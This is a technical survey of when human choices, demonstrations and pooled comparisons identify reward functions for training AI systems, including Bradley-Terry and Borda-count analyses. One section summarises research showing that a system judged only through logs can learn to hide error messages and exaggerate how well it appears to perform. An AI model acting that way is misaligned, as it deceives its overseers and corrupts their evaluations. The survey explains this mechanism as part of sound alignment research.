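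Demonstrations have a different weakness, in that they cannot distinguish reward functions that give the same average over each action's outcomes. Suppose a train is late half the time, and the traveller's reward is 2 if it is punctual and 0 if it is late. Rewards of 3 and −1 have the same average, so they would lead her to choose the same train. If the railway then raises punctuality to 90%, the averages become 1.8 and 2.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, the reward functions that fit the old demonstrations can imply any average reward for that action under the new probabilities. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the state and the action. Comparisons of completed journeys avoid this problem, because the traveller can see whether each train was late.

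### Demonstrations under one condition or two

Inferring rewards from demonstrations is known in machine learning as inverse reinforcement learning, and economists study a closely related problem as dynamic discrete choice. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that the person plans ahead but chooses with logit noise. With the scale fixed at 1, her policy $\pi$ satisfies

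$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward of action $a$ in state $s$. The value function $V(s)$ is the total she can expect from state $s$ onwards, including a bonus for keeping her actions varied, which is what produces the noise. Rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Cao and colleagues prove that we can replace the value function $V$ with any function of the state and still obtain a reward function that produces the observed policy, so we can learn nothing about $V$ from the policy. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to recover, but the policy provides only 30 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The 10 missing numbers are the values of the states.

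*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. An analyst can always add a convention that selects one reward function from those that fit, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does, but the convention provides no evidence about which steps the person enjoys.

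Her choices under a second discount factor do distinguish the original rewards from the altered ones. With the original rewards, the first leg to Ash is worth 1 less than the first leg to Beech, and the second leg is worth 3 more. The log-odds of going via Ash are therefore $-1 + 3\gamma$. With the altered rewards they are $8 - 7\gamma$. Both equal 1.7 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. When $\gamma$ is 0.5, she would go via Ash 62% of the time under the original rewards and 99% of the time under the altered ones.

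The two observations still don't determine every reward. Every journey has exactly one first leg, so adding 5 to the reward for both possible first legs would change no choice under any discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that choices observed under two discount factors, or in two environments, determine the whole reward function up to a constant if actions have sufficiently varied effects on where the person goes next. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this use of a second environment to games, where the learner's own behaviour changes the environment that the other player faces.

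A deadline can play the same role. The last choice depends only on the immediate reward and any final payoff, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this difference is enough to identify the reward function, provided the function stays the same over time and the analyst knows the final payoff.

Discount factors are harder to vary in practice, because the analyst has to know both discount factors and two people who differ in patience may also differ in their tastes. Changing the timetable for one traveller seems safer. Either change must be large, because two nearly identical conditions help as little as the nearly identical menus in the previous section.

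### Summed reward or regret

Developers often ask people to compare short segments that stop before the task is finished. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards within each segment. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{summed reward} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

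where $V^*$ is the return from acting optimally from that state onwards. Suppose each step towards a goal costs 1. Two steps directly towards it and two steps directly away have the same summed reward, −2. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so only the regret model predicts a preference for the first. Similarly, a car speeding towards a wall has lost nothing yet, and therefore has a higher summed reward than a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape.

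Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons by regret identify the set of best policies, with or without noise. Comparisons by summed reward may fail to identify it, even with noise, if the two segments always have the same length. Adding 2 to the reward for every step then cancels out of every comparison, but it changes the reward of −1 per step to +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) likewise notes that constant shifts are harmless only if the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. The first row of the table above avoids this problem because it includes comparisons between segments of different lengths, which reveal the constant.

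Regret also has a limitation, because potential shaping changes $V^*$ and the summed reward by amounts that cancel, leaving every regret the same. If people judge by regret, we can learn from their comparisons what they want done, but not how they value each step.

To find out how people judge segments, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online to compare short clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. They first taught participants the rewards as sums of money, and excluded those who misunderstood the task, leaving 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss, for which lower is better, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a participant actually gave. Regret predicted preferences better than summed reward, but neither model predicted them well.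 Among pairs with the same gap in summed reward, preferences also varied with how much each segment improved the van's prospects, which the summed-reward model cannot explain.

The researchers then trained reward functions on these preferences. With between about 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With several hundred or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. This is good evidence that people consider what could happen after a clip ends, but it comes from one simple game whose rewards the participants had just learned. Judging by regret requires recognising good play, which is much harder in chess than on a small grid.

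Marklund and Van Roy object that it also requires correct beliefs about the environment. Their alternative, described in the previous section, adds to the summed reward the further reward the person expects from the segment's end. This model still recovers a suitable reward function when people judge by summed reward alone, because the expected further reward can be zero. It also works when people judge by regret, if their beliefs are correct. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1, reducing the typical error to 0.1 took roughly 15,000 comparisons. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state, because the expected further reward then cancelled out.

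Comparing whole sequences avoids much of the dispute between regret and summed reward. The two predict the same choices if both sequences start in the same state and finish the task, and chance plays no part. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole sequences even though this makes it harder to work out which steps led to a preference. Comparing whole sequences also doesn't reveal potential shaping.

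### When the person sees only part of the sequence

All the results so far assume that people see everything that happens. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that installs software while the person judging it sees only a log. They assume that the person forms beliefs about what happened and compares expected returns under those beliefs.

Suppose the system can install a package normally or with error messages switched off, and a successful installation produces the same log either way. If the person choosing thinks both kinds of installation are equally likely when she sees that log, her choices reveal only the average of their rewards. A reward of 4 for each would fit her choices as well as 0 for the normal installation and 8 for the one with errors hidden. A system trained on the second pair of rewards would learn to hide errors, even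 if she doesn't want that.

This ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping because it can change the best policy. Lang and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, a change in returns is undetectable exactly when it averages to zero under the person's beliefs for every possible observation and some assignment of rewards to states could produce it. The second requirement can remove the ambiguity. In another of their examples, the system can install a package silently or with a long log that the person dislikes reading. No assignment of rewards to states could produce a nonzero change that averages to zero under her beliefs, so her choices determine the returns up to a constant.

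Using this information requires a model of her beliefs. Standard training assumes she is fully informed, so it rewards behaviour for how good it looks. Lang and colleagues prove that when the resulting policy is worse than the optimal one, the system either increases how often or how much she overestimates its performance, or gives up some real performance to stop her underestimating it. In their simulations of four versions of the two examples, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took her beliefs into account found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the data left the returns ambiguous.

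The simulations supplied the person's beliefs, which a developer would have to estimate. Lang and colleagues show that when the returns are otherwise identifiable, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. However, they doubt that people form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, and suggest modelling people's expectations about only the features that affect reward.

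## What pooled choices leave undetermined

Pooled data, which mix many people's choices without recording who made which, show only the average of their choice probabilities. Very different populations can have the same averages, so an analyst may be unable to tell them apart even if she has unlimited data and knows that everyone follows a logit model with a scale of 1.

### A divided population that looks indifferent

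Suppose a chatbot's answers differ only in how formal they are. In one population nobody cares about formality, so everyone's preference weight is 0. In another, half the people have a weight of +2 and half have a weight of −2. When one answer is more formal than the other by $x$ units, the share of the divided population that chooses it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(2x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-2x) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

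because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. If the difference is one unit, for example, one half of the population chooses the more formal answer 88% of the time and the other half 12% of the time. Every two-option comparison therefore splits 50–50 in both populations, however much the answers differ.

The average weight is zero in both populations, so an analyst who wanted only the average would not be misled. But a developer deciding whether to personalise the chatbot would be misled, because adjusting the formality to each user would benefit nobody in the first population and everybody in the second.

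In a related result, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that M-estimators, which minimise a sum of losses over individual comparisons, cannot in general use anonymous data to estimate the variance of reward gaps across people. The two populations above show that no other estimator can do so either, because both populations produce exactly the same distribution of comparisons.

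A menu of three answers would distinguish the indifferent population from the divided one. If the answers have formality −1, 0 and 1, each gets a third of the choices in the indifferent population. In the divided population, the middle answer gets only 12%, because half the people prefer one extreme and half prefer the other.

### The same share with opposite averages

Pooled comparisons can also hide which option has the higher average reward. Suppose first that everyone values option A above option B by 0.104. A then gets $\sigma(0.104)$, or 52.6%, of the choices. Now suppose instead that 70% of people value A above B by 1, while 30% value B above A by 3. A's share is

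$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.512 + 0.014 = 0.526$$

The data are the same, but the average reward gap in the second population is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, which favours B. A single reward model fitted to this comparison would assign A the higher reward in both cases.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. Once someone chooses B nearly every time, a stronger preference for B hardly affects the data. If the 30% valued B above A by 10 instead of 3, A's share would fall only to 51.2%, while the average gap would fall to −2.3.

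If people's rewards can be any size, a 52.6% share is compatible with any average gap. One person in a hundred could have an enormous preference for either option, and a small adjustment to everyone else's rewards would restore the original share. For such problems, Molinari describes starting with the data alone and then reporting how much each added assumption narrows the set of possible answers. Here, assuming that nobody's gap exceeds 3 in either direction puts the average between −0.21 and 0.52. Assuming that nobody's gap exceeds 1 puts it between 0.09 and 0.13, enough to conclude that A has the higher average. However, pooled comparisons cannot show that either limit holds.

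Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards rank options consistently, which limits an analyst's ability to avoid the problem by aggregating rewards in some other way. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of her choices, so it should not change the collective ranking either. Judging each option by its worst-off person fails this requirement. Suppose Anna's rewards for two options are 1 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and 1. Adding 5 to both of Anna's rewards makes the second option better for the worst-off person, while adding 5 to both of Ben's makes the first option better. An equal-weighted average avoids this if the two people's rewards are in the same unit.

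### Why no method recovers the average in general

Shirali and colleagues turn the problem with averages into a general impossibility result. They call the ranking of options by average reward learnable if some procedure, given enough comparisons, finds it with a probability that exceeds random guessing by a fixed margin. The number of comparisons may depend on the average rewards but on nothing else about the population. They show that this ranking is not learnable from anonymous comparisons when there are at least two options and two types of people, and choice probabilities change continuously with rewards.

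Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had earlier proved a version of the result for two options and two types of people who choose without noise, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang had extended it to the Bradley-Terry model.

One of the proofs hides a population's preferences by diluting them:

1. Take any population, and let $R$ be its ranking of the options by average reward. Multiply everyone's rewards by a large number $\gamma$, then add indifferent people until the original members make up only a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average rewards are unchanged.
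2. In a dataset of $n$ comparisons, the chance that even one comes from an original member is at most $n/\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the dataset becomes indistinguishable from a series of coin flips.
3. A successful procedure would therefore have to output $R$ from coin flips with a probability greater than chance. The same argument applies to every other ranking. With $k$ options there are $k!$ rankings, and they cannot all have a probability greater than $1/k!$.

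This proof is valid, but it shows little about anonymity, because the difficulty comes from estimating an average of rewards that have no upper limit. Even if the analyst knew the exact rewards of everyone in her sample, the sample could miss the few people whose extreme rewards determine the average.

Another of their proofs, inspired by Procaccia and colleagues, does show the effect of anonymity, because its populations produce exactly the same pooled data. In a simplified version, we divide the population into $k$ equal groups, each with a different favourite option and no preference among the others. Within each group, half choose the favourite over any other option with probability $\frac{2}{3}+\tau$ and half with probability $\frac{2}{3}-\tau$, so the group as a whole chooses it two-thirds of the time for any $\tau$ between 0 and $\frac{1}{3}$. When two options are compared, the two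 groups that favour them cancel out and everyone else is indifferent, so every comparison splits 50–50 whatever $\tau$ is.

But the strength of each group's preference depends on $\tau$. Setting the reward for the other options to zero, the group's average reward for its favourite is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{\frac{2}{3}+\tau}{\frac{1}{3}-\tau} + \ln\frac{\frac{2}{3}-\tau}{\frac{1}{3}+\tau}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\frac{4}{9}-\tau^2}{\frac{1}{9}-\tau^2}$$

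This is 0.69 when $\tau$ is 0 and 1.41 when $\tau$ is 0.3, and it grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches $\frac{1}{3}$. By choosing a different $\tau$ for each group, we can put the options in any order of average reward without changing the data. The construction also works when rewards have an upper limit. Knowing that limit therefore doesn't help us rank options that split 50–50, although it restricts how far apart their averages can be.

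The proposition applies when each person may assign any reward to any option in a given set. If rewards depend on the options' attributes in a known way, varying those attributes can resolve some of the ambiguity. For example, if doubling the difference in some attribute doubled everyone's reward gap between A and B, A's share would rise to 55% in the population that agrees and 62% in the divided one.

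### Different rankings behind the same choices

Economists and mathematical psychologists studied a more general version of this problem, in which the noise can have any distribution. They described a population by how often its members choose according to each ranking of the options. Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, credits Henry Block and Jacob Marschak with showing in 1960 that, under certain conditions, choices fit a random utility model exactly when some distribution of rankings could have produced them.

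There may be more than one such distribution, as Peter Fishburn showed with an example in 1998. Suppose a chatbot can give four answers to a question: a short correct one ($a$), a long correct one ($b$), a short wrong one ($c$) and a long wrong one ($d$). Everyone ranks the correct answers above the wrong ones, and nobody makes mistakes. Here are two possible populations:

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
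|---|---|---|
| Consistent tastes | $a, b, c, d$ | $b, a, d, c$ |
| Reversed tastes | $a, b, d, c$ | $b, a, c, d$ |

In the first population, half the people always prefer shorter answers and half always prefer longer ones. In the second, people who want correct answers to be short want wrong answers to be long, and the rest want the opposite. No ranking appears in both populations.

The two populations give the same shares on all eleven menus with at least two answers. Four menus contain both correct answers, and each correct answer gets half the choices. Six menus contain exactly one correct answer, and everyone chooses it. The remaining menu contains only the two wrong answers, which also get half each. To tell the populations apart, the analyst would need to know whether the people who chose $a$ over $b$ are the same people who chose $c$ over $d$, and no single choice can show this.

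### Testing the model without finding the rankings

Choice shares can nevertheless show that no distribution of rankings fits. For an option $x$ in a menu $A$, Block and Marschak defined a quantity that adds and subtracts the shares of $x$ in $A$ and in every larger menu:

$$q(x, A) = \sum_{A' \supseteq A} (-1)^{|A' \setminus A|}\, P(x \mid A')$$

The sign is positive when the number of extra options in $A'$ is even and negative when it is odd. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that if a random utility model is correct, $q(x,A)$ is the share of people who rank $x$ below everything outside $A$ and above everything else in $A$.

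Suppose there are only three options, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Then $q(b,\{b,c\})$ is the share of $b$ when $a$ is missing, minus its share when $a$ is available. This difference is the share of people who choose $b$ only when they can't have $a$, so they must rank the options $a, b, c$. The same calculation works for the other five rankings, so the shares determine the whole distribution.

No random utility model can fit choice data that imply a negative share of people. For example, if $b$ got 40% of choices from $\{b,c\}$ but 45% from $\{a,b,c\}$, then −5% of people would have to rank the options $a, b, c$. As Colonius recounts, Falmagne showed that a random utility model fits if and only if no value of $q$ is negative.

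Both chatbot populations pass the test with the same values. For example, $q(c,\{c,d\})$ is one half in each, so half the people rank $c$ third, but this doesn't tell us whether those people rank $a$ or $b$ first. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, explains the ambiguity by treating each ranking as a path that starts from the full set of options and removes the best remaining option at each step. All the paths here pass through $\{c,d\}$. Half the people reach it by removing $a$ and then $b$, and the other half by removing $b$ and then $a$. From there, half remove $c$ next and half remove $d$. The values of $q$ determine how many people take each step, but not how many of those who removed $a$ first go on to remove $c$ third. Turansick notes that Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik (1986), among others, established that choice shares determine only how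 many people take each step.

Turansick also proves that this is the only way uniqueness can fail. More than one distribution fits the data if and only if two rankings that occur in the population have the same options in their top group but order both that group and the remaining options differently. This requires at least four options, and with four or more it always happens if every ranking has positive probability, as it does under logit noise. So even data that fit a single logit model perfectly are compatible with many distributions of rankings.

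The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of options. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) compare the number of rankings with the number of independent equations that choice shares can provide if the analyst observes every menu. Four options have 24 rankings and at most 23 equations, while seven have 5,040 rankings and at most 430 equations.

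### Assumptions that select one answer

Restricting the rankings that people may have can restore uniqueness. One such restriction, single crossing, requires that people can be lined up so that the preference between any two options changes at most once along the line, and always towards the option that comes first in an order the analyst has chosen. Turansick applies it to Fishburn's example. With the order $a, b, c, d$, only the population with consistent tastes satisfies the restriction, while with $a, b, d, c$, only the population with reversed tastes does. Since both populations fit the data equally well, the analyst's choice of order determines which one is identified.

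Other restrictions have more independent support. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if the options are lotteries over a fixed set of prizes and everyone maximises expected utility, choice frequencies determine the distribution of preferences. But people often violate expected utility theory in experiments, so Lin (2026) asks in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* which weaker theories preserve this result. It holds in a model that adds one parameter for how strongly a person dislikes disappointment. In another model, which lets people give some prizes more weight than their probabilities warrant, it holds with three prizes but fails with four or more. Lin concludes that a theory can be mathematically close to expected utility without guaranteeing a unique distribution of preferences.

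Any restriction that guarantees uniqueness must exclude most of the preferences people might have. Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, proves that the fraction of all rankings that a model with this guarantee can admit falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows.

### What the frequencies do determine

Pooled data determine how often the population chooses each option from each menu offered. This is enough to forecast its choices from those menus, but may not be enough for new ones. Suppose people split 50–50 between every pair of three options. If we assume only that each choice follows some ranking, a given option could get anything from 0% to 50% of the choices when all three are available. It gets none if everyone ranks it second, and half if half the people rank it first and the rest rank it last. Sher and colleagues show how to calculate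 such bounds with linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values compatible with a set of linear equations. The same method bounds the share of people who hold each ranking. In the chatbot example, the share who rank the answers in the order $a, b, c, d$ could be anything from 0% to 50%.

When the analyst observes choices from every menu, the data determine exactly how many people rank each option first, second, third and so on. Sher and colleagues add that the data also determine how many people prefer one menu to another. Suppose a railway must run either a slow and a fast train or a slow and an express train. The travellers who prefer the first timetable are those who would choose the fast train if all three were available. If 45% would choose the fast train, 35% the express and 20% the slow one, the first timetable would win a vote by 45% to 35%, with 20% indifferent.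 The analyst still could not tell from the vote which timetable has the higher average reward, because the travellers who want the express might care much more about the outcome.

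## What a single reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Developers usually fit one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's comparisons, even though pooled data cannot in general show which option has the higher average reward. With enough data, the fit still converges to a definite answer, but when people's rewards differ, that answer is usually not the average of their rewards.

Suppose half the people value response A above response B by 4, and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 2. A's share of the choices is the average of two logistic functions:

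$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(0) \approx 0.741$$

A person with the average gap would choose A with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. The reward model has to convert the 74.1% into a single gap, and the gap that produces it is 1.05, about half the true average. In general, if $g$ is a person's reward gap between two responses and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over people,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)] \neq \sigma(\mathbb{E}[g])$$

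The two sides are equal if everyone has the same gap, but otherwise they usually differ. The left side describes the data, while the Bradley-Terry formula assumes the right side. Shirali and colleagues point out that standard training would recover the average reward only if the two sides were approximately equal.

With a single pair, the model can at least reproduce the observed share, but with three responses it may be unable to reproduce all the shares. Suppose the half who care also value B above a third response, C, by 4. B then beats C 74.1% of the time, the same share by which A beats B. But A beats C only 75.0% of the time, because the people who care were already choosing A nearly every time and the rest still choose at random. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two shares needs a gap of 1.05 for each and so predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, which means no set of scores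 can produce all three shares.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed choice frequencies, where distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a pair with observed share $p$ and predicted share $q$, this is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero when the prediction $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The average training loss on the pair is $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which equals $D(p\,\|\,q)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. Minimising the loss over the whole dataset therefore minimises the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

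The fitted rewards depend on these weights. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit puts A 0.74 above B and B 0.74 above C. It predicts that 68% of choices favour A over B, 68% favour B over C and 81% favour A over C, against observed shares of 74%, 74% and 75%. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, the model matches the observed share for that pair and predicts 63% for the other two. If hardly any are between A and C, it matches the other two and predicts 89% for A over C. The population is the same in all three cases, and the discrepancies remain however much data the developer collects.

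A perfect fit doesn't show that people agree, either. The population in the previous section that was evenly divided over formality produces 50–50 splits, which a model fits exactly by giving every response the same score. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. A developer could produce such data by taking every "chosen" response from a strong language model and every "rejected" one from a weak model. A response's score would be the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's, and the data would contain no human judgements.

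### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted model ranks the responses by their Borda counts. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response from the set. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

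To see why, let $p_{ij}$ be the share of people who choose response $i$ over response $j$, with $p_{ii}$ set to one half, and let $\hat r_i$ be the fitted scores. When labellers compare all pairs equally often, the loss is at its minimum when

$$\sum_j \sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) = \sum_j p_{ij} \quad \text{for every } i$$

The model predicts the right total number of wins for each response, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Its predicted total for response $i$ is $f(\hat r_i)$, where $f(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - \hat r_j)$ increases with $t$. So one response scores higher than another exactly when it has more total wins.

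The theorem requires unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give every response its own score. Shirali and colleagues extend it to cases where some responses appear more often than others, provided both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. A response's score then rises with its win rate against a response drawn from that distribution. They prove this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that similar conclusions hold for reward models.

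A response can have a high win rate even if nobody likes it very much. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The last third value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries both have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the fitted model ranks it first.

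Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly need the information. Training on pooled comparisons would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, which would help most users a little and harm the minority a lot.

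Differences between people are only one source of this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model. For example, labellers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A model trained on both sets combines the two criteria by Borda count, just as it would combine the preferences of two groups of people.

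Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that labellers may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Suppose a labeller likes A best, B almost as much and C least. If she reports preferring C to B, she lowers B's win rate and so helps A finish first, even though A is not part of that comparison.

### When the mix of comparisons changes the winner

Because the Borda count depends on which responses a developer samples, changing the sample can change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally large groups of people:

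| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the other group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average reward. It also beats the first 50.2% of the time. But the first response beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second beats it only 52.0% of the time. The more often the third response appears, the more this advantage counts. The win rates below assume that the first two responses appear equally often:

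| How often the third response is sampled | Win rate of the first | Win rate of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% |
| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% |
| 33% | 52.4% | 50.7% |

Increasing the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% therefore reverses the order of the top two, with the crossover at about 3.7%. Near that share the two are nearly tied, so a developer would need an enormous dataset to notice the reversal. The last row matters more in practice, because sampling all three responses equally gives the wrong one a clear lead.

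Noisier choices would correct the error in this case. If everyone's reward gaps were half as large relative to the noise, the second response would rank first under equal sampling. Smaller gaps fall on the middle part of the logistic curve, which is nearly straight, so averaging people's choice probabilities gives nearly the same result as applying the curve to their average reward gap. A developer therefore gets closer to the average reward when people's choices are fairly random than when they are nearly certain.

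Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%), and inferred each group's reward for each answer from how often the group gave it. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The Borda count with equal sampling instead ranked the third answer highest, although each group ranked it only second or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the Borda winner again.

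This shows that real distributions of opinion can produce the reversal, but it is weak evidence about how often the reversal occurs in reward models. The researchers selected the question, though they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. Nobody compared the answers in pairs, and the calculation assumes that everyone in a political group has the same rewards. The question also concerns the respondent's own next car, so its answers are not ones a chatbot could give to everyone.

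### How much each person counts

The Borda count describes the ranking of options, but it doesn't show whose preferences the model follows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, answer this for rewards that are weighted sums of attributes. Let $w$ be the list of a person's preference weights and $X$ the list of attribute differences between two responses, so that her reward gap is $X \cdot w$. The fitted weights $\hat w$ satisfy

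$$\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma(X\cdot\hat w)\,X] = \mathbb{E}_w\,\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma(X\cdot w)\,X]$$

This is again the condition that predicted wins match actual wins, now for each attribute instead of each response.

Suppose the attribute differences are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A standard identity called Stein's lemma gives $\mathbb{E}[g(X)X] = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(X)]$ for any smooth function $g$. The gradient of $\sigma(X\cdot w)$ is $\sigma'(X\cdot w)\,w$, so applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ gives

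$$\hat w \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_w[k(w)\,w], \qquad k(w) = \mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X\cdot w)]$$

The true average would give everyone the same $k$. The derivative $\sigma'(z)$ equals $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 0.25 when a person is indifferent, 0.10 when her gap is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. People who are nearly certain of their choices therefore have a small $k$, and the fit gives their preferences less weight.

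To put one of Aouad and colleagues' examples in terms of a chatbot, suppose half the people put a weight of 2 on accuracy and −1 on length, and the other half put 0 on accuracy and 1 on length. The average weights are 1 on accuracy and 0 on length. If attribute differences are independent and have a variance of 1, $k$ is 0.14 for the people who care about accuracy and 0.21 for the others. The fitted model then gives length 23% as much weight as accuracy, so a developer who used it would train the chatbot to write longer answers even though the average weight on length is 0.

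The fit caps the influence of people with strong preferences but doesn't ignore them. $k(w)$ shrinks only in inverse proportion to the strength of someone's preferences, so the product $k(w)\,w$ levels off instead of vanishing. With a single attribute, a person whose weight is 10 has about 1.9 times as much influence as a person whose weight is 1. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that in the limit the fit ignores the people who care most.

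Whether the cap is a fault depends on what large weights mean. As shown earlier, we cannot tell from one person's choices whether she cares a lot or chooses with little noise. If people with large weights care more, the fit gives them too little influence. But if everyone cares equally and some people are more careful, an average of the weights would give the careful people too much influence, and the cap partly corrects this. Aouad and colleagues assume that the noise is the same for everyone, which rules out the second possibility.

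### Counting agreements instead of fitting probabilities

Aouad and colleagues propose a different training loss, called the sign estimator. Minimizing it gives the reward function that scores the chosen response higher in the most comparisons, regardless of how much higher. That function ranks responses by their average reward if people's preferences are symmetric about their average, meaning that for every group whose weights deviate from the average in one direction, an equally large group deviates by the same amount in the opposite direction.

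The proof is short. Let $t$ be the average reward gap between two responses and $e$ a person's deviation from it. The pooled share of the first response is

$$h(t) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(t + e)]$$

If $e$ is symmetric around zero, then $h(0)$ is one half, because people with deviations of $e$ and $-e$ are equally common and $\sigma(e) + \sigma(-e) = 1$. Since $h$ increases with $t$, the first response wins a majority exactly when its average reward is higher. Ranking responses by average reward therefore agrees with the majority on every pair, and no other reward function can agree with more of the choices.

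The population that disagreed about accuracy and length is symmetric. If one answer is more accurate by $a$ and longer by $b$, the gaps in the two halves are $2a - b$ and $b$. These add up to $2a$, so the more accurate answer always wins a majority, whatever its length. Unlike the standard fit, the sign estimator would correctly give length no weight.

The method recovers only the direction of the average weights, not their size. This may be enough for a developer who adjusts the penalty on departing from the starting model anyway, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. The method also needs comparisons between responses that are nearly tied, since pairs with a large majority for one response don't show exactly where the majority changes.

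The data requirement is moderate. With $n$ comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a well-specified Bradley-Terry model. The exponent of one third stays the same as the number of attributes grows, whereas methods that estimate the whole distribution of preferences typically converge more slowly. The computation is harder, because the number of agreements jumps as the weights change and finding the exact maximum is intractable in general. Aouad and colleagues therefore use a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

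Symmetry holds in the most common mixed logit model, in which preference weights are normally distributed. It fails when a minority cares much more than the majority, as in the previous section's 70–30 population. The sign estimator follows the majority, so it chooses A even though B has the higher average reward. Aouad and colleagues use a similar population to show that standard training can go wrong, but their own method makes the same mistake there. The students who need the Pell Grant are another such minority. Symmetry also fails when economists use skewed distributions for the weight on cost, as they often do to rule out people who enjoy paying more.

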